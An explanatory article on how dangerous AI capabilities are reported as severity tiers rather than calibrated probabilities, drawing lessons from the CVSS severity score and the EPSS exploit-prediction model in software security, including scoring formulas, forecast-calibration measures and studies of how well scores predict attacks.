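# Severity Ratings and Calibrated Likelihoods in Scoring Dangerous AI Capabilities

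## What a severity rating says and what a probability says

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or growing a pathogen. AI developers run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. Developers usually publish the result as a tier with a name such as High or Critical. Such a tier is a severity rating. It measures how bad things could get if someone used the capability, but not how likely that use is. Companies rely partly on these results to decide which models to release, to whom, and with which safeguards, so it matters whether a developer that finds a dangerous capability reports the tier, the probability of harm, or both.

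Software security practitioners have already had a version of this argument. They long ranked flaws by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10. Many now also consult EPSS, a model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given publicly catalogued flaw within the next 30 days, updated daily.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is typical of tier reporting. On 1 September the company announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given a high-level goal. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built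 a second test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, a JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate assessment led by human experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release but gave no figure for the chance that somebody would do serious damage with Astra in the following year.

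### What the tests measure

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says such assessments aim to find out whether models "have capabilities that could increase the risk of high-severity harms". The methods include question sets, hacking exercises and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people by comparing how they do on a task with and without it.

A skill does not by itself cause harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno describes the path from skill to harm as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can bring: money, expertise, materials and access. AI adds rungs, and how much they matter depends on which rungs the actor already had. The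 gate's height represents only how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

Musheno's biology figures show how wide the gap can be. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model (one of the most capable available) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work at the bench. Someone who read only the first result would overestimate how much those models helped novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

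### Capability, severity, likelihood and risk

Discussions of dangerous AI often run four different quantities together.

Capability is what the model can do under test conditions. Severity is how bad the consequence would be if someone used that capability or if it went wrong. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Likelihood is the probability that a stated event happens within a stated period. It depends on the model, but also on who wants to attack, what other tools they have, who can get access, and how well the safeguards work. When the concern is the model's own conduct, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds another factor, the model's propensity to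 use its capabilities.

Risk combines severity with likelihood. The EU's AI Act defines it in the same way: under the European Commission's *Article 3*, risk is how probable a harm is, taken together with how severe it would be. In its simplest form the combination is a product, and with several possible outcomes it is a sum of products:

Expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each h is the size of the harm.

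Suppose two models, X and Y, have both reached the Critical tier for cybersecurity, and a major attack using either one would cause $200 billion in damage. The developer of X gives access only to vetted security teams and monitors what they do, and the chance of such an attack within a year is 1 in 100,000. Anyone can download Y and remove its safeguards, and the chance is 1 in 1,000. Expected harm is $2 million a year for X and $200 million for Y. These figures are invented, but ordinary differences in how models are released could produce a hundredfold gap. X and Y share a tier because it measures only what they can do, while the likelihood of an attack also depends on other factors, such as who can use the model and whether its safeguards can be removed.

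In practice, one tier can include models with different capabilities. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI rated three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, High for both cybersecurity and biology. It described only Sol and Terra as able to find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported in November that the company's two newest models are both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology.

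Tiers can also put hazards in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses an old example in which one tank spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military safety standard, both leaks would arguably get the top frequency grade, but the second would get the worse severity grade, so it would be rated High and the first only Medium. Yet the first tank loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The frequency scale has no higher grade for the more frequent leak, so severity alone determines the ranking.

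A single figure for expected harm can also hide the difference between a likely small loss and an unlikely large one. A certain loss of $1 million and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected value, but a government might reasonably treat them very differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the established standards do not require a single value for risk, and warns that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The same review describes how loose the current rules are on format. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assess both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. But the code accepts either a single word such as "critical" or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

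*FUSE* (2026), a framework for scoring dangerous capabilities, multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model complies with by the average severity of those answers, which graders rate in points. A model that complies one time in ten with answers rated 10 points gets the same score as a model that always complies with answers rated 1. The score looks like expected harm, but its unit is points per request, and the paper states explicitly that it is not a calibrated probability of real-world harm. A statement that a risk cannot be ruled out does not give a probability either. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), several developers now report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" level of risk. This tells readers what the tests failed to exclude, but they could attach almost any percentage to it.

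In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare two kinds of limit a developer could set. One is defined by a model's capabilities and the other by risk, for instance that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They thought risk limits more principled, because they address what people actually care about and would make it harder for a company to rationalize whatever risk it found. But they judged estimates of AI risk to be highly unreliable, and saw that a hard risk limit would tempt companies to produce low ones. They recommended that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and then make decisions mainly on the capability limits. Much of their case depends on the quality of the estimates, and forecasters in other fields, especially weather, have ways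 of measuring the quality of theirs.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good set of probabilities has two properties, calibration and discrimination. Probabilities are calibrated if events happen about as often as forecast, so that about 10% of the events given a 10% probability happen. They discriminate well if cases in which the event happens are ranked above cases in which it doesn't. Both properties relate to the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the event happens.

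The commonest overall measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability for a case, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of cases. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Because the error is squared, a forecast of f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p) when the true chance of the event is p. This is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.

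Suppose a catalogue holds 1,000 software flaws and attackers later exploit 20 of them, a base rate of 2%. Three forecasters had assigned probabilities in advance.

Forecaster A gave every flaw a 2% chance of being exploited. Each of the 20 exploited flaws adds (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 to the total, and each of the other 980 adds 0.0004. The sum is 19.6, and dividing by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0196.

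Forecaster B gave 30 flaws a 50% chance each of being exploited, and attackers exploited 15 of them. B gave the other 970 flaws a chance of about 0.5% each, and attackers exploited 5. The squared errors add up to 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 for the first group and about 5 for the second. Dividing the total by 1,000 flaws gives a score of about 0.0125.

Forecaster C picked the same 30 flaws as B but gave them 100%, and gave all the others 0%. C was completely wrong 20 times, with 15 false alarms and 5 misses, and each error adds 1. C's score is 0.0200.

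C therefore scores worse than A, even though C knew something about which flaws attackers would target and A knew only the average. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) attributes this to the Brier score combining calibration with discrimination. Statisticians have known since the 1970s how to separate the two. The score equals calibration error, minus resolution (how far outcome rates in the forecaster's groups differ from the base rate), plus a constant that depends only on the base rate, here 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

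| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.50 |
| B: 50% for 30, about 0.5% for 970 | 0 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.87 |
| C: 100% for 30, 0% for 970 | 0.0075 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.87 |

C gained exactly as much as B from sorting the flaws, but lost slightly more than that through overconfidence. The last column, the area under the curve (AUC), measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited flaw had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unexploited one, with ties counting half. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, changing the forecasts without changing their order leaves the AUC the same, so it does not reflect C's overconfidence. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives a more extreme example, a model that ranks cases perfectly but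 whose probabilities are badly off, because it gives every negative case slightly under 50% and every positive case slightly over.

Whether C's fault matters depends on the job. If a maintenance team has time to fix 30 flaws and wants a list, C's list is as good as B's. Attackers will exploit 15 of the 30 flaws on it, a precision of 50% (security researchers call this efficiency). Attackers will exploit 20 flaws in total, so the list has a recall of 75% (coverage). A's forecasts would do no better than picking 30 flaws at random, which would catch fewer than one exploited flaw on average. C's fault does matter if the team has to decide whether each fix is worth the money. Suppose a fix costs $6,000 and an attack costs $10,000. B's 50% implies an expected loss of $5,000, so the fix is not worth it. C's 100% implies an expected loss of $10,000, so a team that believes C will overspend on every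 flaw on the list.

When an event is rare enough, the Brier score hardly penalizes a forecaster for giving it a 0% chance. This weakness matters for rare disasters. A forecaster who gave all 1,000 flaws 0% would score 0.0200, the same as C and barely worse than A.

If enough cases accumulate, anyone can test a severity scale's discrimination by checking whether cases in the Critical tier lead to harm more often than those in the High tier. Nobody can check a tier's calibration, because it has no stated frequency to compare with the outcomes. Governments sometimes address this by attaching numbers to their categories. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, assigns a range of probabilities to each of its five likelihood categories, with each range five times higher than the one below.

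### What makes a probability checkable

A percentage alone is no easier to check than a tier. No outcome could contradict the statement "There is a 3% risk from this model." Before anyone can score a probability, the forecaster has to name an event, a period and a population of cases, and someone has to record whether the event happened in each case (the outcome label).

Older industries do this routinely. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Each rule specifies an event, and the flight-hour or plant-year gives both the period and the unit to count. But a fleet that flew ten million hours a year at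 exactly the aviation limit would expect one such failure in a century, so checking the number against accident records takes a long time.

For an AI model, a checkable version might be the probability that, within 12 months of the model's release, criminals use it in an attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. An investigator would have to establish, for each large attack, whether the model played a part. The population could be models, jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards), or attempted attacks, and each choice gives a different number of cases to learn from.

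The number of cases matters a great deal. Suppose one forecaster says 2% and another says 4%. Over 1,000 cases, they expect 20 events and 40. Chance would usually move the first count by only four or five either way, so the record will show who was closer. Over 50 cases, they expect one event and two, and luck could easily produce either. OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity had only one member when the company announced Astra's rating in September 2026.

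## CVSS, the severity score for software flaws

Software security has a long record of severity scores and later attacks, which AI evaluation lacks. Analysts have given CVSS scores to well over 100,000 flaws, and security companies and governments keep lists of the ones attackers later used, so researchers can compare the scores with actual attacks.

An advisory council to the US government created CVSS, and FIRST, a US-based non-profit, now owns and manages it. Each publicly catalogued flaw has an identifier called a CVE, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, usually lists a CVSS score beside it. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes version 3.1, from 2019, as the most widely accepted. FIRST published version 4.0 in 2023.

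### From eight judgements to one number

To score a flaw under version 3.1, an analyst picks a value for each of eight base metrics. The values of seven metrics have fixed weights, and the eighth metric, Scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

| Base metric | What the analyst judges | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
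| Attack Complexity | Whether the attack needs conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether another person has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component's own security authority | Unchanged, Changed |
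| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (three metrics) | How badly the attack exposes data, alters data or stops the component working | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no action by a user. The impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high, and Scope is unchanged. Under NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the analyst first combines the three kinds of damage:

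Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

The other four weights give the exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The base score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Here 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical, so this flaw is Critical.

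Each further kind of damage adds less than the one before. One High rating gives an impact sub-score of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.915. If the analyst decides that Scope has changed, a longer impact formula applies, some privilege weights go up, and the total rises by 8%. The example flaw would then score 10.7, which the cap reduces to 10.0.

Version 4.0 replaces this formula with a lookup table. FIRST also dropped Scope, and analysts now rate damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. To build the table, FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 groups. Experts compared representative combinations, and the working group used the comparisons to rank the 270 groups by severity. Each group has a score in the table, and small adjustments separate the combinations within it. The labels cover the same score ranges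 as before. The example flaw scores 9.3 under version 4.0 if it does no damage to other systems.

### Arithmetic on ordered categories

None, Low and High are ordered categories. They show which of two impacts is worse, but not by how much, so any weights that keep the order would represent the analyst's judgement equally well. *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, objects that FIRST turned ordered categories into numbers and did arithmetic on them without giving any evidence or theory to justify the formula.

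The weights can decide which of two flaws ranks higher. Suppose flaw P lets anyone on the internet do limited damage of all three kinds, easily and without a user's help. Flaw Q is just as easy to exploit and does severe damage of all three kinds, but only for an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. P scores 7.3 and Q scores 7.8. If the weight for Low impact were raised from 0.22 to 0.30, still between None at 0 and High at 0.56, P would score 8.2 and rank above Q, even though the assessments of both flaws were unchanged.

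The formula also adds exploitability to impact, whereas expected harm multiplies likelihood by damage. Suppose a flaw has the same impact as the worked example but requires physical access, unusual conditions, administrator rights and a cooperative user. Its exploitability is 0.12, about 32 times lower than the example's 3.89. If exploitability were a probability, expected harm would fall by the same factor, but the CVSS score falls only from 9.8 to 6.0.

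Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) examined the wider problem in risk matrices, which are grids that assign a rating to each pairing of a likelihood category with a severity category. It showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, ranking by matrix can be worse than ranking at random. CVSS has many more possible scores than a matrix has cells, but analysts still produce each score by choosing from sets of two, three or four words.

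FIRST did have a method for choosing the constants in version 3. Its specialist group sorted real flaws into severity categories, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until its scores matched those categories to within 0.5 points. NIST (2022), a report Spring co-wrote, measured how far the formula's scores were from the nearest set of scores that agreed completely with the experts' recorded opinions. The average distance was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. The weights are not arbitrary, because they reproduce a group of specialists' judgments of whole flaws, but neither the fitting nor the check used data on attacks or losses.

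### Analysts who score the same flaw differently

The formula always gives the same number for the same eight values, but analysts often disagree about the values. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. The study concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, which experienced analysts had said often caused arguments, and took the correct answers from FIRST's published examples.

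One of the flaws let attackers exploit Adobe Acrobat with a malformed PDF. Its correct Attack Vector is Local, because the fault is in a program that opens a file on the user's own machine, and about 60% of participants chose that answer. The other 40% chose Network, and some of them pointed out that the file arrives over the internet. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on Scope for each of the five flaws for which the researchers examined it, and one participant compared asking ten people for their opinion to tossing ten coins.

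These disagreements can change the label. Suppose two analysts agree that the Acrobat flaw has low complexity, needs no privileges, requires a user to open the file and has high impact of all three kinds. If one chooses Local and unchanged Scope while the other chooses Network and changed Scope, the first gets a score of 7.8 (High) and the second gets 9.6 (Critical).

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same software flaws again, and 68% of these participants gave at least one flaw a different severity label. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 changed, 24 downwards and 27 upwards. This looks more like noise than the result of participants learning something about the flaws, which would probably have moved more of the ratings in the same direction.

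The results probably overstate how inconsistent everyday scoring is, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked metrics and flaws that are hard to score consistently. Half of the repeat ratings concerned missing protections that many analysts would not call vulnerabilities. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) used a more representative sample, 30 flaws drawn at random from the 100 that FIRST's group had used to define the standard. Security specialists and security students were more accurate than computer science students, but their scores still varied a lot.

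In the 2023 survey, participants who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, though those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better. About 30% had never read it. One participant admitted to deciding that a Low score seemed about right for a flaw, then choosing Physical as the Attack Vector to produce that score.

### How well high scores predict attacks

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, compared 49,599 flaws in the NVD with 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen in viruses or network attacks. They used CVSS version 2 and their own bands instead of FIRST's. Their counts give the following rates of exploitation.

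| CVSS score | Flaws in the NVD | Seen in attacks | Share seen in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to below 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |
| All | 49,599 | 1,277 | 2.6% |

The score does somewhat predict which flaws attackers use. They used flaws in the top band about seven times as often as flaws in the bottom one, and the three bands together have an AUC of about 0.70, against 0.50 for guessing. But a security team that patched everything scoring 6 or more would have had to fix 27,884 flaws, over half the database. It would have fixed 79% of the flaws that attackers used, but those would have made up only 3.6% of its patches, not much better than the 2.6% it would get by picking flaws at random. Patching only flaws scoring 9 or more would raise that share to 8.7% but miss more than half of the flaws that attackers used.

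But raw counts can mislead, because Symantec mostly sees attacks on software that its customers run. Allodi and Massacci therefore used the case-control method, which medical researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. The cases were the flaws in Symantec's records. They repeatedly drew random samples of NVD flaws that resembled the cases in other respects, then checked whether flaws with higher scores were more likely to have been exploited. In the samples they reported in most detail, which they matched on impact, 5% of the flaws scoring 6 or more appeared in Symantec's records, compared with 1.4% of those scoring less. They estimated that patching by CVSS score reduces risk by about 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 5.3), which they called negligible next to the 43% reduction from wearing a seat belt.

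This comparison is unfair to CVSS. The seat-belt figure is a relative reduction in deaths, and in relative terms the low-scoring flaws were about 72% less likely to be exploited. So few flaws are exploited that even a very good score could not produce a difference of 43 percentage points. Matching on impact also removes much of what the score measures, leaving mostly exploitability. In version 2, nearly all flaws had an exploitability between 8 and 10, whether or not attackers had used them.

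Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, reached the harsher conclusion that fixing a flaw just because its CVSS score is high is equivalent to picking flaws at random. The earlier raw counts support only the weaker claim that CVSS is bad at identifying flaws that defenders can safely leave alone. Of the flaws that Symantec had never seen in an attack, 56% scored 6 or more.

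Evidence about attackers was much more useful. In the 2013 study's matched samples, criminal attack kits included 93 flaws that scored 6 or more, and 82% of those were in Symantec's records. Attackers also seemed to weigh effort against reward. Flaws of medium complexity and high impact made up 33% of those in Symantec's records, but only 8% of the NVD. A weighted sum of separate metrics does not capture this trade-off well. Symantec's records leave out attacks aimed at particular organizations, so the study is a better guide for ordinary companies than for, say, a nuclear plant.

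*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test with fewer attacks. It examined 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly security updates between April and July 2024. Thirteen of them were in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. Twelve of the thirteen scored 7 or more, but so did more than half of all 600. A rule of patching everything that scored 7 or more would therefore have had an efficiency below 4%, against a base rate of 2.2%. With only thirteen cases, the rule's true coverage could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%.

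Koscinski and colleagues argue that all thirteen should have scored above 9, since attackers were exploiting them. CVSS was not built to meet that standard. A flaw that lets an intruder read a few files does not become more damaging because many intruders use it. Their finding about ties is a better criticism. Six flaws tied for first at 9.8. Version 3.1 has 2,592 combinations of base values, and only the one in the worked example above produces 9.8, so the analysts must have given all six identical descriptions. When the researchers tried to list the top 20 flaws by CVSS, ties expanded the list to 198.

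They also scored the flaws with three other systems: EPSS, which gave most of the thirteen exploited flaws low probabilities; an exploitability index based partly on a neural network; and SSVC, a decision tree that produces a recommended action instead of a number. Only five flaws made the top 100 in all four systems, and a standard measure of agreement was close to zero for every pair. Some of this disagreement comes from the method. The researchers divided the numerical scales into ten equal bins and counted two systems as agreeing when a flaw fell in the same bin on both, but a severity of 7 need not correspond to a 70% chance of exploitation. Rank correlations, which avoid this problem, showed a weak to moderate relationship between CVSS and EPSS.

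The September 2026 study by Hellsten and colleagues, who work at Aalto University and the defence company Lockheed Martin, compares scores with each other and not with later attacks. It therefore cannot show which system predicts best. The researchers reconstructed the network of a Ukrainian power company that hackers attacked in 2015 and looked up the flaws in its software and in more modern equivalents. For 113 flaws with complete scores under both version 2 and version 3, the mean went up from 6.37 to 7.55. The average flaw's score changed by 1.5 points, and one changed by 5.7. On version 3's bands, the mean moved from Medium to High because FIRST had rewritten the formula. (Taking a mean assumes that the gaps between scores are meaningful, which is exactly what critics of the arithmetic deny.)

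The ranking of the flaws changed less between versions than their scores did, with rank correlations of 0.86 for exploitability and 0.82 for impact. The study also reports an average gap of 5.4 points in exploitability, largely because the scale's maximum fell from 10 in version 2 to 3.9 in version 3. CVSS correlated only moderately with EPSS and with IronMiner, Lockheed Martin's own threat score. EPSS and IronMiner, which are both meant to reflect exploitation, had a correlation of 0.77 with each other.

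Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining them in a priority score that multiplies the CVSS score by a number for the SSVC action and by 1 plus the EPSS probability. They describe it as a heuristic, but it still gives likelihood too little weight. If two otherwise identical flaws have a 1% and a 99% chance of exploitation, the last factor is 1.01 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a 99-fold difference in likelihood less than doubles the score.

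### The score and the patching rule

FIRST never meant CVSS to predict attacks, which is a defence against the criticism that it predicts them badly. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* says the scores indicate how severe a flaw is relative to other flaws, and the base score assumes a reasonable worst case across all the environments where the software runs. FIRST tells users not to treat the score as a measure of risk. Guidance reproduced in *Understanding CVSS v3.1* recommends supplementing the base score with information about the user's own systems, and preferably using a fuller risk assessment that also considers exposure and threat.

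FIRST also provides optional metrics for this purpose. Threat metrics, called temporal metrics in version 3.1, cover factors such as whether working attack code exists. Environmental metrics cover how much the affected system matters to its owner and how it is protected. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* presents the base score as a common starting point and shows organizations how to add the other metrics in stages.

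Many organizations stop at the base score. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of participants used CVSS to decide what to fix first, but only 55% used either of the optional scores at work, although 70% wanted to adapt the base score in some way. The NVD does not supply the optional scores by default because they depend on the date and the organization. The practice of patching by base score also came partly from government guidance. Allodi and Massacci quote a US government protocol that told organizations to use base scores to help prioritize their fixes, and federal agencies had CVSS-based deadlines until a 2026 directive ended them. The defaults in version 4.0 also encourage reliance on the base score. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, an analyst who leaves out the threat and environmental metrics gets a score that assumes the highest severity for both.

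Filling them in would help, but less than the defence suggests. Version 3.1 multiplies the score by 0.91 if there is no known attack code. This lowers the worked example to 8.92, which rounds up to 9.0 and is still Critical. If there is also an official fix and the reports of the flaw are unconfirmed, the score falls to 7.8, which is still High and is the lowest the temporal metrics can take it. Version 4.0 gives threat more weight. The same flaw drops from 9.3 (Critical) to 8.1 (High) if nobody has reported an attack or published attack code. But neither version makes the score proportional to the chance of an attack.

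Most of the failure to predict attacks therefore comes from using CVSS to decide what to patch. Allodi argued in a doctoral thesis that ranking risks by severity alone assumes every flaw is equally likely to be exploited. Estimates from the Ukrainian power-grid study suggest how wrong that assumption can be. EPSS estimated the probability of exploitation at about 1% or less for a quarter of the 113 flaws, and at 99% for one. Even a perfect severity score would have led defenders to patch the wrong flaws if attackers had other priorities.

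CVSS would have defects as a severity score even if nobody used it to predict anything. Analysts would still disagree about Scope under version 3.1, large groups of flaws would get the same score, and the ranking of some pairs would depend on weights that reflect a committee's opinion.

CVSS also has no unit of damage, so a score of 8 does not mean twice the damage of a score of 4. Even with an accurate probability for every flaw, a security team could not multiply it by the CVSS score to get an expected loss. Suppose the flaw in the worked example affects both a payroll server, whose loss would cost a company $5 million, and a test machine, whose loss would cost $5,000. The payroll server scores 9.8, and the test machine scores 8.0 if the analyst uses version 3.1's environmental metrics to mark its need for confidentiality, integrity and availability as low.

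## How the exploit predictor EPSS was built

EPSS estimates the likelihood that a vulnerability will be exploited, which CVSS leaves out, but it does not estimate the damage. Five researchers from the security companies Cyentia and Kenna Security, the RAND Corporation and Virginia Tech presented the first version in 2019. The fifth version, released in June 2026, scores more than 318,000 CVEs every day. The builders had to define an event, record when it happened, collect facts that were public beforehand, fit a model to them and check that the predicted probabilities matched how often the event occurred. A similar forecast for AI misuse would require the same steps.

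### The event

In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) predicted whether attackers would exploit a flaw within 12 months of its publication as a CVE. They chose 12 months because it was the only period that all their sources of attack data had in common. It also covered most patching decisions. In a study of almost 300 companies, the median time to fix a flaw was 100 days, and companies fixed three quarters of flaws within 392 days. They needed a full year of observation for each flaw, and their sample was 25,159 CVEs published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers exploited 921 of these within 12 months, a base rate of 3.7%.

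Security teams found this target impractical because they were usually deciding what to fix in the next round of patches. It also made no sense for older flaws, whose 12 months had already passed. Version 2 therefore switched to the 30 days after scoring. A score of 0.10 now means a 10% chance that sensors will record an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate can rise when someone publishes attack code and fall as interest fades, and the builders can check it after a month instead of a year.

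### The record of attacks

EPSS counts a flaw as exploited when someone tries to exploit it, even if the attempt fails. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* defines exploitation activity as evidence of such an attempt, and *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) includes attempts against machines that do not have the flaw. If a criminal's program tries a ten-year-old attack on every address it can find, the flaw counts as exploited that day even if every owner has already patched it. EPSS therefore estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit the flaw where a sensor can detect it, not the chance that a particular company will be broken into.

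The sensors belong to organizations that share their records with the project. In 2019 these partners were Proofpoint, Fortinet, AlienVault and GreyNoise. The version 3 list included the Shadowserver Foundation instead of Proofpoint. F5 Labs, the research arm of a network-security company, joined later. Some sensors are intrusion detection systems, which mostly work by comparing traffic with signatures of known attacks. Others are honeypots, decoy computers that legitimate users have no reason to contact.

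For every CVE and every day, the researchers enter a 1 if any partner saw an attempt and a 0 otherwise. Between July 2016 and December 2022 they collected 6.4 million 1s, an average of about 2,700 CVEs a day. The attempts involved 12,243 different CVEs, 6.4% of the 192,035 published by then. In December 2022 alone, sensors recorded attempts on almost 8,000 CVEs. The monthly figure had reached around 12,000 by March 2025, according to *Introducing EPSS v4*, a post by Empirical Security, which now trains the model. By then the project had started to include malware and detections on individual computers.

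A 0 is weaker evidence than a 1, because a 0 means only that no sensor detected an attempt. The sensors miss attacks for which nobody has written a signature. They mostly monitor the public edges of networks, so they are poorly placed to detect attacks on cars, medical devices or factory controls. Jacobs and colleagues also cannot separate criminals' attempts from those of other researchers. They believe that harmless testing makes up only a small part of the traffic but have no reliable way to measure it.

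The label also doesn't record how widely attackers use a flaw. A flaw they try once on one company gets the same label of 1 for that day as a flaw they try on thousands. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than 10% of organizations.

The builders use KEV, the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, only as an input and not as a source of labels, because an entry shows that a flaw was exploited at some point, but not on which days or whether exploitation continues. FIRST points out that a listing could reduce later attacks by prompting defenders to patch, or increase them by attracting attention.

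### The inputs

Version 3 used 1,477 variables for each CVE. The researchers had started with 28,724 and discarded the ones that rarely occurred.

| Kind of input | Variables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Whether Microsoft makes the software |
| Type of weakness | 188 | Whether the flaw is a buffer overflow |
| Description text | 147 | Whether it mentions a "remote attacker" |
| References | 17 | How many web pages the CVE record links to |
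| CVSS metrics | 15 | Whether an attacker needs privileges |
| Security testing tools | 4 | Whether the scanner Nuclei can look for the flaw |
| Published exploit code | 3 | Whether the attack toolkit Metasploit includes it |
| Public lists | 3 | Whether KEV includes it |
| Social media | 3 | How many tweets mentioned it in the past week |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

Most of these variables hardly affect the scores. Jacobs and colleagues calculated SHAP values, which split each forecast into contributions from its inputs. As a group, the variables for published exploit code contributed most. The number of references was the largest single contributor, followed by the description terms for remote attackers and code execution, and then by attack code in the public archive Exploit-DB. A long list of references probably means that many people have studied a flaw, so it helps predict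 attacks even though the links themselves do not cause them.

Some of the inputs are estimates. More than 73,000 older CVEs had only version 2 CVSS scores, so the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the version 3 metrics. It got every metric right for about 75% of the CVEs used to test it.

FIRST also records when each fact became public, so the builders can reconstruct what was publicly known on a given day. Without those dates, a model could learn from attack code that appeared only after the attacks had started. It would then do better in tests on old data than in real use.

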